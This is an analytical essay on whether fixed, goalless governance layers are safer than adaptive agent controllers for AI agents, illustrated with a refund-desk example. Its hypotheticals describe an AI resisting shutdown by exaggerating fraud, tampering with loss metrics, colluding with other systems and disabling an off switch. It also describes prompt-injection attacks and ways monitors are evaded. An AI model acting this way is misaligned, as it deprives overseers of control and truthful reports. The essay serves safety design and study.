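# Is a deterministic, non-agentic governance layer safer than an adaptive agent?

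## What is being compared, and what "safer" means

A governance layer is a component that sits between an AI system, called the governed system, and the things that system can affect. When the governed system proposes an action, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database, the layer determines whether the action takes effect, and in what form. Such layers became a practical concern once developers turned large language models into AI agents by connecting them to outside software ("tools") and letting them carry out tasks with many steps.

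Researchers and engineers disagree about what the governance layer should be. Some want a fixed, bounded controller with no goals that can only allow an action, block it, or dampen it by letting it through in a weaker, slower or smaller form. Others argue that people learn to get around fixed rules and that rule writers cannot foresee everything, so the layer has to adapt and may have to be an agent itself.

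An online shop might have a customer-service agent that reads complaints and proposes refunds, and a governance layer that approves refunds of up to $100 immediately, delays those above $100 and up to $500, and blocks anything larger. Each limit is a fixed rule, which is a written condition on recorded features of an action and does not change while the system runs.

Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sells something close to this kind of layer. Its documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with two requirements: only a user named John may process refunds, and refunds must be $500 or less. The rule, written in AWS's policy language Cedar, permits John's request when the amount is under 500. A refund of exactly $500 therefore meets the stated requirements, but the rule doesn't permit it. The error is small, but it illustrates two traits of the design: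 the layer will repeat the error every time the case comes up, and anyone who reads the rule can find it.

An adaptive agent in the same position is a governance layer that pursues a safety objective, chooses its own means and changes its behavior with experience. The shop tells it only to "prevent losses from refunds". The agent might ask for a photograph of the broken kettle, or notice that forty new accounts share one delivery address and refuse all their refunds. It might also discover that refunds fall when customers cannot find the complaints form, and hide the form, which the instruction does not rule out.

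### Three properties under one label

The labels "deterministic and non-agentic" and "adaptive agent" each combine answers to three separate questions. The first is whether chance affects the verdicts. A deterministic layer gives the same verdict whenever the recorded input and the rules are the same. The second is whether experience changes the rules while the layer runs. The third is whether the layer chooses its outputs to bring about a future state of the world, which a non-agentic layer does not do. The answers vary independently, as some possible designs for the refund desk show.

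| Design | Deterministic? | Learns while running? | Goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits at $100 and $500 | Yes | No | No |
| Neural fraud classifier with frozen weights | Yes | No | No |
| Random spot check on one refund in twenty | No | No | No |
| Fraud score that retrains every night | Yes, between updates | Yes | No |
| Fixed program that searches for the plan with the lowest refund losses | Yes | No | Yes |
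| Adaptive agent | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

The frozen classifier has the same three answers as the written limits, but relying on it is very different. Its verdict on a given refund never changes, yet nobody can read its weights and work out beforehand which refunds it will pass. Much of what people like about "deterministic" layers is legibility, which determinism does not provide. The spot check is not deterministic, since it can treat two identical refunds differently, but it has no goals and is easy to understand.

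Language models further complicate the comparison. A model judge is a language model that reads a proposed action, usually with its context, and returns a verdict. It need not be an agent or learn during use. *The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that is a proposal and not a standard, first checks actions against a fixed list of forbidden patterns and then uses a model judge. This judge reads the action without its context. It is also stateless: it carries nothing over from one case to the next, so it cannot pursue a plan across cases. Whether it is deterministic depends on how the operator runs the model.

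*ActGov* (2026) instead uses a language model only to fill in certain fields of the record (the finite set of features of an action and its history that the layer uses to decide), for example by classifying where a parameter of the action came from. Written conditions then determine the verdict, so the same record always produces the same verdict. But the record is only as reliable as the model that filled it in, a dependence obscured by the word "recorded" in the definition of determinism.

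The arguments for a fixed controller rely on different properties. An auditor who wants to replay last month's decisions needs determinism. A test carried out before launch remains useful only if the rules don't change afterward. The worry about instrumental goals, that a controller might work toward ends of its own, applies only to goal-directed controllers. So a proof that goal-seeking controllers are dangerous would not apply to the fraud score that is retrained nightly. Showing that fixed rules become outdated supports changing them more often, but justifying a layer with a goal requires a further argument.

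### From the reference monitor to the policy layers of 2026

The fixed controller descends from an idea in 1970s computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared a malicious user who was authorized to log in and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorized uses. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell.

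Anderson set three requirements: the mechanism must resist tampering, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. He then assessed Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, against them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism broke the third, because nobody could completely analyze its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A frozen neural classifier fails the third requirement today.

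The idea's limits were also clear from the start. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, that the building and communication lines were secure, and that the hardware worked. The monitor compared requests with authorizations and did not assess whether an authorized user had good reasons for a request.

Saltzer and Schroeder developed this line of thought into general design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of them recur throughout the present debate. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object; for a governance layer, this means that no action can take effect without passing the layer's check. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that some of the principles had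 become standard in the profession, but that simplicity and complete mediation, the two that advocates of a fixed governance layer need most, had "failed to thrive".

Other fields arrived at similar arrangements. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, trace their layer for robots partly to the Simplex architecture, in which a well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one. They also trace it to research on groups of software agents, where Law-Governed Interaction enforced rules through an external mechanism instead of relying on each agent to comply.

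By 2026 the pattern had become a commercial product for AI agents. AWS's March 3 announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against stored policies before allowing or denying it. The policies sit outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without modifying the agent. AWS offers these controls because agents may misread business rules or exceed their authority, according to its documentation page *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

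In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) see the whole industry converging on the premise that, because a language model's reasoning is not deterministic, a deterministic layer independent of the model has to enforce policy at the point of action. They name Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a gateway from Cisco, and A2AS, a framework from the security firm Wallarm. The convergence looks somewhat looser than that because, by their own account, A2AS applies its written policies mainly by placing them in the model's context and relying on the model to follow them. Its designers concede that the model may misinterpret the policies or follow them only in part.

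### Who argues for which side

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, make the most developed case for a deterministic layer in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and the agent's model receives these and its owner's instructions as one stream of text, with no unforgeable mark to tell them apart. Training may lower the rate at which such attacks succeed, they argue, but it cannot guarantee that none will. They would therefore let the model propose actions from a finite list of types and give a small program outside the model the power to refuse them. Their theorem about this gate requires it to be deterministic, impossible to bypass and free of language models, so determinism alone is not enough.

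Bhattarai and Vu promise only authorization security, which means that no forbidden action takes place. They distinguish it from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. In the shop, a correct gate ensures that no $600 refund goes out, but a thief who asks for $90 still gets paid. Jin (2026) promises even less in *Agentao*. He builds a runtime in which the model proposes actions and the host program authorizes them, but he disclaims any formal guarantee of safety.

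Critics of fixed rules are easier to find than advocates of a full adaptive agent. Some of these critics would keep the layer deterministic but let its rules express more. Joshi and colleagues object that most policy engines can only permit or forbid actions, while real organizations attach duties to permissions, such as notifying the head of security after installing software. *SecureGARD* (2026) argues that policies written in advance around particular tools do not capture what an action means or what it changes, so they are hard to apply to other tools.

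Qin and colleagues' layer is a step closer to an agent. It monitors actions after admitting them, plans a recovery when something goes wrong, and can roll actions back, but it follows written policies and recovery strategies and does not set its own aims. In 1,000 randomized simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions, though simpler methods that only filter actions beforehand intercepted them equally well. The layer did better when conditions drifted during execution, reducing unsafe continuation from 100 percent to 22.2 percent. The simulation provides some evidence for a more active layer that handles monitoring and recovery, but it does not show whether the layer should have a goal or learn.

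### A definition of "meaningfully safer"

A comparison needs a common measure. A miss is a harmful action that the layer lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. Over some period, such as a month:

Expected loss = (expected misses × average cost of a miss) + (expected false blocks × average cost of a false block) + expected harm that the layer itself causes

One layer is safer than another if its expected loss is lower at equal usefulness. A dampened action counts as a partial loss. For example, an honest customer whose $300 refund is delayed loses something, but less than if the shop had refused it. Misses include harm done through permitted actions, such as the $90 theft, so a layer with perfect authorization security can still have many misses.

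The comparison already counts the harm from false blocks, but that harm is hard to estimate, and an operator who underestimates it will conclude that the safest layer is one that refuses everything. To prevent this, the comparison also requires equal usefulness, which means holding constant the share of legitimate work that gets done. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets that could be used here, fewer than 5 percent false blocks on representative tasks and a loss of less than 10 percent in the rate of task success, but they report no test against them.

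Making an agent safer can also make it more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which checks of an action's parameters and the database's state, written in a few lines of code, raised both task success and compliance. The checks stopped actions that would have silently corrupted the database and left the agent unable to finish its task.

A practitioner's article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, describes three failures that match the terms of the formula well. A layer that intervenes too aggressively reduces usefulness and trust. One that is too weak provides oversight only after the event. The layer also becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined what happens when it is running in a degraded state. This last problem affects simple controllers too. For example, a refund gate that blocks whenever its database is unreachable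 will block every customer during an outage.

Each design can do better than the other on one term and worse on another. Fixed limits pass every fraud below $100, where an adaptive agent might spot the pattern. They also block every honest claim above $500, which an agent could examine on its merits. But an agent told to prevent losses has a standing reason to refuse doubtful customers, so it could block either more or fewer honest claims than the fixed limits do. The fixed gate does better on harm from the layer itself, because it can do so little.

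Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed layer lets through 60 fraudulent refunds a month and the adaptive agent lets through 20. At $80 each, the losses are $4,800 and $1,600. Each system also wrongly stops 40 honest refunds a month, at a cost of $50 each. Ignoring harm from outages, the agent saves $3,200 a month. But suppose the agent also has a small chance of doing something drastic that costs $500,000, such as locking thousands of honest customers out of their accounts because people without accounts claim no refunds. The agent then costs more on average if the chance of such an event exceeds 0.64 percent a month, or about once in thirteen years. The shop would struggle to learn from experience whether the chance is above that threshold, because even at twice the threshold, the agent would have about an 86 percent chance of getting through its first year without an incident.

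## What is gained when the controller has no goals

If a shop gives an agent the goal of keeping refund losses down, the agent can lock out honest customers without malfunctioning, because doing so is an effective way to achieve that goal. The case for a controller without goals starts from the expectation that goal-directed agents will often find methods like this, and that some of these methods help achieve almost any goal.

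Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. It is the idea that certain subgoals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so we can predict something about an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal (Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Self-preservation is the standard example, since an agent that is switched off cannot work toward its goal. An agent also has reason to protect the goal itself, because it will stop pursuing that goal if someone rewrites it. Other commonly listed subgoals are acquiring resources and information and keeping options open.

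Applied to governance layers, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with a goal about the future tends to value staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining influence, because each of these makes the goal easier to achieve.
2. A governance layer already holds power over other systems.
3. A goal-directed governance layer would therefore have a reason to protect and extend its power, and a head start in doing so.
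4. Operators install such layers because the governed system might misuse its influence. A goal-directed layer gives them a second system that might do the same.

Most of the disagreement is about how much weight the word "tends" can bear.

Suppose the shop's agent has the goal of keeping refund losses low over the coming year, and the manager plans to turn it off for a week in December. Losses would probably rise that week, so the goal gives the agent a reason to avoid the shutdown, which it could make less likely by exaggerating the current level of fraud. The manager is also considering giving it a new goal that weighs losses against complaints, a change that would be bad by the standard of its current goal. The agent could ask for customers' browsing histories or control of the returns warehouse, since both would help it prevent losses. If it can write to the accounts, it could relabel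 refunds as "goodwill credits", which would lower measured losses while the shop paid out as much as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a general form of this cheating called reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that scores it. The paper cites a result that, where tampering is feasible, combining it with self-preservation is the optimal way to maximize reward.

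Written limits at $100 and $500 can do none of these things. They apply to a refund in the week before a planned shutdown just as they do in any other week, because they don't refer to what happens afterward.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the intuition. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy selects an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future.

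The power of a state is then, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward an agent can expect from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

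A small example shows why optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose a controller can end up permanently in one of three states: off, running with its present access, or running with wider access. It maximizes average reward over unlimited time, so only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 99 alternatives to being off, and a different reward for each state, avoiding shutdown is optimal in 99 percent of arrangements.

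To support a claim about "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of swapping its values among the states, and prove that the versions favoring shutdown never outnumber those favoring some other long-run outcome. The result follows because an agent can reach many states while it is running and none after it stops, so the proof does not need to assume any humanlike will to survive.

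The assumptions are strong, however. The world is finite and fully observable, and the agent acts optimally. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward, although it extends in part to agents that discount the future very little. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The count also treats every arrangement of rewards equally, while a designer tries to choose a good one. Optimal behavior does not, by definition, involve seeking power. In a small environment they construct, the move toward the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time when rewards are drawn at random.

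Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a wide gap remains between such results and a prediction about real agents. Showing that power would help an agent achieve many goals does not show that many agents will pursue it, and the claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree is much stronger still. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

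*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends part of the inference. If a goal requires an agent to operate for some period, then turning it off early reduces how far it achieves the goal, whatever the goal is. But the paper concedes that this doesn't establish how strongly the agent would be inclined to avoid shutdown, and calls it "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He proves a more general version of instrumental convergence, but shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He argues that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

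I think Thorstad's objection has less force for an operator choosing a governance layer than it has in the debate about human extinction. A refund controller that slightly resists being replaced, or leaves an awkward figure out of a report, adds to the expected loss even though this is far from a catastrophe. The operator only has to compare that added loss with the fraud the agent would catch.

Thorstad's point about competing values does apply here. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A refund agent built on a language model would probably also reject hiding the complaints form if someone asked about it.

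But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system behaves after training that rewards results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximize a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. According to the paper, trainers who penalize power-seeking whenever they notice it could also end up rewarding models for doing it discreetly. Discreet power-seeking would be especially troublesome in a governance layer, because the operator relies on the layer's reports to notice when something is wrong.

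### Fewer goals or fewer powers

Unlike the adaptive agent, the fixed controller has no goal and can return only three verdicts. Much of the gain in safety comes from the limit on verdicts, although the argument from instrumental convergence is that it comes from the lack of a goal.

If an agent still aims for low losses but can only allow, delay or block refunds, it can no longer hide the complaints form, edit the accounts or request browsing histories. It could still use its decisions strategically, for example by delaying large refunds until customers give up. If the shop's software updates pass through the same layer, it could also block the update that would replace it. A controller without a goal might block that update too, because of a badly written rule, but it would not do so to avoid being replaced.

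The safety gained by giving the controller no goal therefore depends on what passes through the layer. At a desk that handles only refunds, the gain is fairly small. In a layer that controls updates, passwords and shutdown commands for hundreds of systems, strategic vetoes could be very damaging. Such a layer is closer to the concentrated power for which Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive. Operators can also reduce the danger without changing the goal, by ensuring that their own commands to the layer never need its approval.

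Bengio and colleagues also suggest intermediate restrictions, such as narrowing a system's knowledge to one domain, limiting its actions, or letting it plan only over a short horizon. An agent that plans only a few hours ahead has no reason to resist being replaced next month.

### A learned controller without goals

A controller can also lack goals without following fixed rules. Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose a "Scientist AI", a learned system that would explain the world but not act on it. Its world model would generate theories to account for the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both would explicitly track their uncertainty. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk were within a tolerance that people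 had chosen.

Suppose the shop sets its tolerance for fraud at 5 percent. The guardrail might estimate a 1 percent chance of fraud for a $700 claim with good evidence of a defect and approve it, although the fixed limits would block it. It might estimate 60 percent for a $90 claim from one of forty new accounts that share an address and refuse it, although the fixed limits would pay it. The guardrail has no goals, yet it makes the distinctions that critics of fixed rules want from an adaptive agent.

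Keeping a system this capable free of goals is difficult. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world and that has a single best solution. They would also ask the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This is meant to deal with self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. A refund desk could have the same problem. If a high fraud estimate leads to a long delay, some honest customers will abandon their claims, and the shop may take this as confirmation that they were frauds.

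They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because it would get closer to the single correct solution, whereas they think agents become riskier as they grow more capable. But this is still a research plan, and the expectation depends on the training objective working as intended. As with the frozen fraud classifier, an operator would also lose written limits that people can read. Someone worried mainly about instrumental goals may accept that loss, but an auditor who wants to know the rules beforehand probably would not.

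### An agent behind a filter

A layer without goals does not make the whole system goalless. Suppose a learned planner proposes a robot's movements and a learned overseer approves or rejects each one. The overseer has learned to reject any movement that would disable the robot's off switch. Defenders of this design have argued that although the planner may have goals, the combination doesn't, because the planner can't act without the overseer's approval.

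This claim seems too strong. If the overseer rejects a tenth of the planner's proposals, the robot still carries out whichever of the rest best serves the planner's goal. The weaker claim that the robot is safer with the overseer than without it holds as long as the overseer recognizes the dangerous plans.

Actions that disable a robot's off switch may be hard to recognize. For example, a planner could steer the robot into a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so that the remote off switch looks untouched but does nothing when pressed. To know to reject that movement, an overseer would have to predict its consequences about as well as the planner can. An overseer this capable would need extensive training, which might give it goals of its own, including some that become visible only after deployment.

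Whether an overseer has an incentive to influence the future depends on how developers train it. Rewarding it for low losses over a quarter creates that incentive, while rewarding it for judging each action correctly creates no obvious one. If the overseer and the system it oversees both acquire goals, they might benefit from colluding against the operator, whereas a written limit cannot collude. Bengio and colleagues include collusion between AI systems in their survey of dangerous behaviors.

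An overseer with only a veto still has few ways to do harm beyond obstruction. It can be useful even if it is less intelligent than the planner or a person, because it can check every action in real time, which human supervisors cannot do. A modest overseer that catches crude attempts removes some of the risk, but it would be a mistake to count on it in the case of the metal enclosure.

### Will useful tools stay tools?

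Developers may later turn a controller without goals into an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative to autonomous agents. Such a tool answers questions and recommends actions, as Google Maps recommends a route, and a person decides whether to follow the advice. Critics, including the essayist Gwern Branwen, replied that competition pushes developers to turn their tools into agents, because a tool that has to wait for a person to act on each recommendation is slower than an agent that acts by itself.

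This could easily happen at the refund desk. Delayed claims pile up, so the shop lets the layer email customers to ask for a photograph. Later it lets the layer choose which questions to ask, and then someone adjusts that choice so that cases close more cheaply. The layer now selects questions to reduce payouts, although nobody decided to give it a goal. Qin and colleagues measured an improvement in their simulated robots when the layer monitored actions and planned recoveries, which is a small example of why operators are tempted to give the layer more to do.

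A governance layer probably faces less pressure to become agentic than AI products in general, because predictability is a large part of what its buyers pay for. Some pressure remains, since false blocks and slow queues cost money. The operator therefore has to keep choosing to leave the controller without goals, and has to remember that the people or models revising its rules do have goals.

### Controllers built to defer

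The best reply in defense of adaptive agents is that designers can give them a goal that makes them accept correction, a property called corrigibility. Under an influential 2015 definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, creates only agents that obey the same rules, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

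In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward function can guarantee all five requirements for corrigibility. His proof covers a class of environments that contain a shutdown action, a way for the agent to rewrite its own rewards, and catastrophes that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. He therefore splits the reward into five scores: deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and, last, success at the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights so far apart that no amount of task success can make up for a failure to defer.

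In the simplest version, the agent decides once whether to act, wait for a human's approval, or turn itself off. Waiting earns a deference score of +1, and each alternative earns −1. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy then waits whenever waiting is possible. This follows almost directly from the premise, since an agent that values waiting above everything else will wait. His scheme is for AI assistants, but a refund controller built on it would send every verdict to a clerk, which the shop presumably bought the controller to avoid.

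Deference alone does not guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy the corrigibility conditions for a single decision and still leave people worse off on average. To prove that his design benefits them, he assumes a vigilant human who turns the agent off whenever shutdown looks better than the proposed action, given the available information. A clerk approving the four-hundredth refund of the day may not be that vigilant.

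One theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of failure over a series of decisions made with imperfectly learned scores. The bound holds only if each of three safety margins exceeds a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. One of these margins can be no larger than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, but it must exceed a quantity that is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The bound therefore covers only agents that give the next decision less than a ninth of the weight of the present one, and such agents hardly have a goal about the future. With γ that low, the bound also loosens more than ninefold with each added decision, and for ten decisions it is over 400 million times as loose as for one.

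Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible. Another option is to restrict agents to a class simple enough to check, which he thinks people are unlikely to accept. He may be right about the systems that do the work, but supporters of fixed rules propose this restriction only for the controller.

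*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids the need for constant approval by letting an agent learn when to ask. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, a local shift toward acting that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. Their incentives must be linked through a shared quantity that rises by as much as either one gains by changing its own behavior. Apart from any change in that quantity, being asked must not make the human better off.

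One test of the idea used a simulated grid where an agent's existing route ran through newly forbidden squares. The agent learned to ask near those squares, the human learned to oversee there, and the resulting route had no violations, even though the human's correction was a random choice among safe moves. But under the rules of the game, if the agent acts without asking, its action goes ahead even when the human has chosen to oversee, so the protection depends on the agent having learned to ask. A fixed gate would block the forbidden squares from the first move, provided that someone had programmed it with their locations.

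## What a fixed rule guarantees when every action must pass it

Unlike a trained agent, a gate with the forbidden squares programmed into it can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the agent proposes. Bhattarai and Vu describe such a gate in enough detail to show where the guarantee comes from.

Their gate starts from a finite list of action types, each with set fields to fill in. A research assistant might have six: search for documents, read one, summarize one, write to memory, send an email, and declassify information so that it can go somewhere less protected. Every action then goes through three steps:

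1. The model proposes an action by choosing a type from the list and filling in its fields, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. It cannot send commands to the email program itself.
2. A checker that contains no language model compares the proposal with the policy. It also uses the context, which includes the user's identity, the scope of the session, and labels for how sensitive each piece of information is and where it came from.
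3. If the checker returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the action into a real command. If it returns "deny", the action does not happen.

Suppose the assistant retrieves a paper containing hidden instructions to email its owner's private key to an attacker, and the model proposes that email. The checker denies it, whether or not anyone has recognized the paper as an attack, because the key comes from a source labeled confidential and nobody has declassified it.

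The checker is a function σ(a, p, c) that always returns allow or deny, where a is the type of action, p its parameters and c the context. By Bhattarai and Vu's Theorem 4.1, if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. By "correctly implemented" they mean that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action.

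The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a forbidden action took effect. Since nothing bypasses the gate, σ must have returned "allow" for it, but σ returns "deny" for every forbidden action. The theorem nearly restates its own conditions, so the hard part is making those conditions true. It is still useful because the proof doesn't depend on the model's motives or reasoning. An operator can swap in a stronger or less honest model without redoing the proof, as long as the new model cannot break the conditions.

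Determinism and the absence of a language model contribute little to this proof. If a model judge replaced σ and nothing could bypass it, no action the judge denied could take effect either, but nobody could say beforehand which actions it would deny. Persuasive text cannot influence σ because σ's rules depend on facts such as labels and recipients, not on how convincing a text is. Bhattarai and Vu instead credit σ's being deterministic and outside the model, but a frozen classifier is deterministic too, and the right wording can still get past it.

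### What the argument against learned filters proves

Many production systems have a second language model review commands before they run, according to *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents that work in a computer terminal. Bhattarai and Vu would put the gate there instead. They argue that a learned filter cannot give the gate's guarantee if it reads the same stream of text as the model it guards. According to their theorem, if a system decides what counts as an instruction purely from the content of the text, some text from an attacker will have a nonzero chance of passing as a trusted instruction.

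The proof is a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it describes any boundary learned from content as forgeable "by construction". Taken literally, the theorem also fails for a useless filter that rejects every instruction, since such a filter cannot be fooled.

Suppose the shop's manager sometimes types "refund order 1182 in full", and a customer puts the same words into a complaint, along with whatever markers normally surround the manager's messages. A filter that receives only the text gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. If it usually accepts the instruction from the manager, it will usually accept it from the customer too. More training does not help, because the messages differ only in who sent them, and the text does not show that.

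This shows that the safety of such a filter is statistical. It does not show that the filter is less safe than a fixed gate, and Bhattarai and Vu explicitly do not claim that every deployment will be compromised or that learned defenses never help. The theorem does not give the size of the probability, which could be one in ten or one in a billion. The shop's gate meets its guarantee but still approves every $90 fraudulent refund. A learned filter would offer no guarantee, but one that stopped eight out of ten of these frauds would lose less money on small refunds.

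The guarantee matters most against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The governed system doesn't search for weak points in this way when it makes an honest mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that defenses centered on the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful adversaries, so builders should harden the whole system and expect individual parts to be unreliable. This conclusion is more modest than Bhattarai and Vu's, and it is about as much as the theorem supports.

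The theorem covers only filters that judge by the text alone, so an operator could get around it by attaching a tag to each message, from outside the model, recording who sent it. A model judge would then have the information that separates the manager from the customer. It could still misread or ignore the tag, so a guarantee would need ordinary code that acts on the tag. Not every deployed monitor gets such information from outside the model. In experiments on three deployed command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a model-based monitor judging text that the agent controlled.

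### Four conditions that can fail

The gate's guarantee depends on correct code, complete mediation, a checker that the governed system cannot alter, and a trustworthy context.

Researchers have the best tools for the first of these. Bhattarai and Vu list five components that must work correctly: the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the part that labels information and checks where it flows, the adapters, and the audit log. A fault in an adapter, for example, could turn an approved email into a different one. *Tether* reduces the risk in the policy engine by verifying it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The verified policy compiles directly into the monitor that runs. The proof can rule out coding errors, but it cannot show that the operator chose a sensible policy.

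Complete mediation is harder, because agents have many ways to act. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where an agent calls its tools sees only the actions the agent declares. If a declared action starts a program that does something else, the monitor misses it. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor lower down, where all data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. Even full coverage isn't enough if the monitor can't tell what an action does. According to *Tether*, earlier monitors assume structured requests with a known meaning and an explicit target, whereas a terminal command can be ambiguous about both. Coverage can also shrink after installation. The threats Jin and colleagues list include a plugin or sub-agent that gives an agent more possible actions than its user expected.

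The third condition is that the governed system cannot rewrite the rules, the checker or the log. Designers often assume that this condition holds. *Kairos*, for instance, assumes that its monitor resists tampering. An agent that can edit files on the computer where its checker runs would break this condition without proposing a forbidden action.

Finally, σ's decisions are only as reliable as the context it receives. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that a resumed session accepted a forged record. A checker could apply its policy perfectly to such a record and still permit the wrong action. Some of the context may also be unavailable. *Kairos* observes that whether an action is authorized often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance. It concludes that a monitor that can only allow or block actions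 must lean toward either stopping legitimate work or letting attacks through.

Even when all four conditions hold, permitted actions can do harm, as in the example of the $90 thief. Bhattarai and Vu therefore call such boundaries one essential layer, not a complete solution. An agent can also follow every rule and still choose badly among permitted options, for example by recommending a poor kettle because the seller planted praise for it on a web page.

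### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a defense against planted instructions that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models. One reads only the owner's request and writes a short program for the whole task before it sees any outside content. The other reads the outside content but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values came from outside, and checks any security policies before each tool call. A planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, but it can change what the second model writes and so affect which of the planned steps run. For example, if the program refunds every customer whose message describes a defect, a false description triggers a refund.

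The most recent figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested CaMeL in teams where one agent delegates work to specialists. The tests used a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and banking. They included no security policies, so the results reflect only the protection gained by fixing the program beforehand. Across five models, with 949 attack cases for each, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when every agent ran it.

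All the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated it as coming from its owner. An attacker could redirect the team even though each agent kept to its own program. This is a failure of trustworthy context, and it shows that guarantees for each agent do not guarantee the behavior of the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap with multi-CaMeL, which sends outside text between agents through a separate channel, and no attack in the benchmark then succeeded.

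*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the rules change during a task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Progent blocks all other calls. As the agent gathers information, the language model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If they do, the change needs approval; otherwise Progent adopts it automatically, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval.

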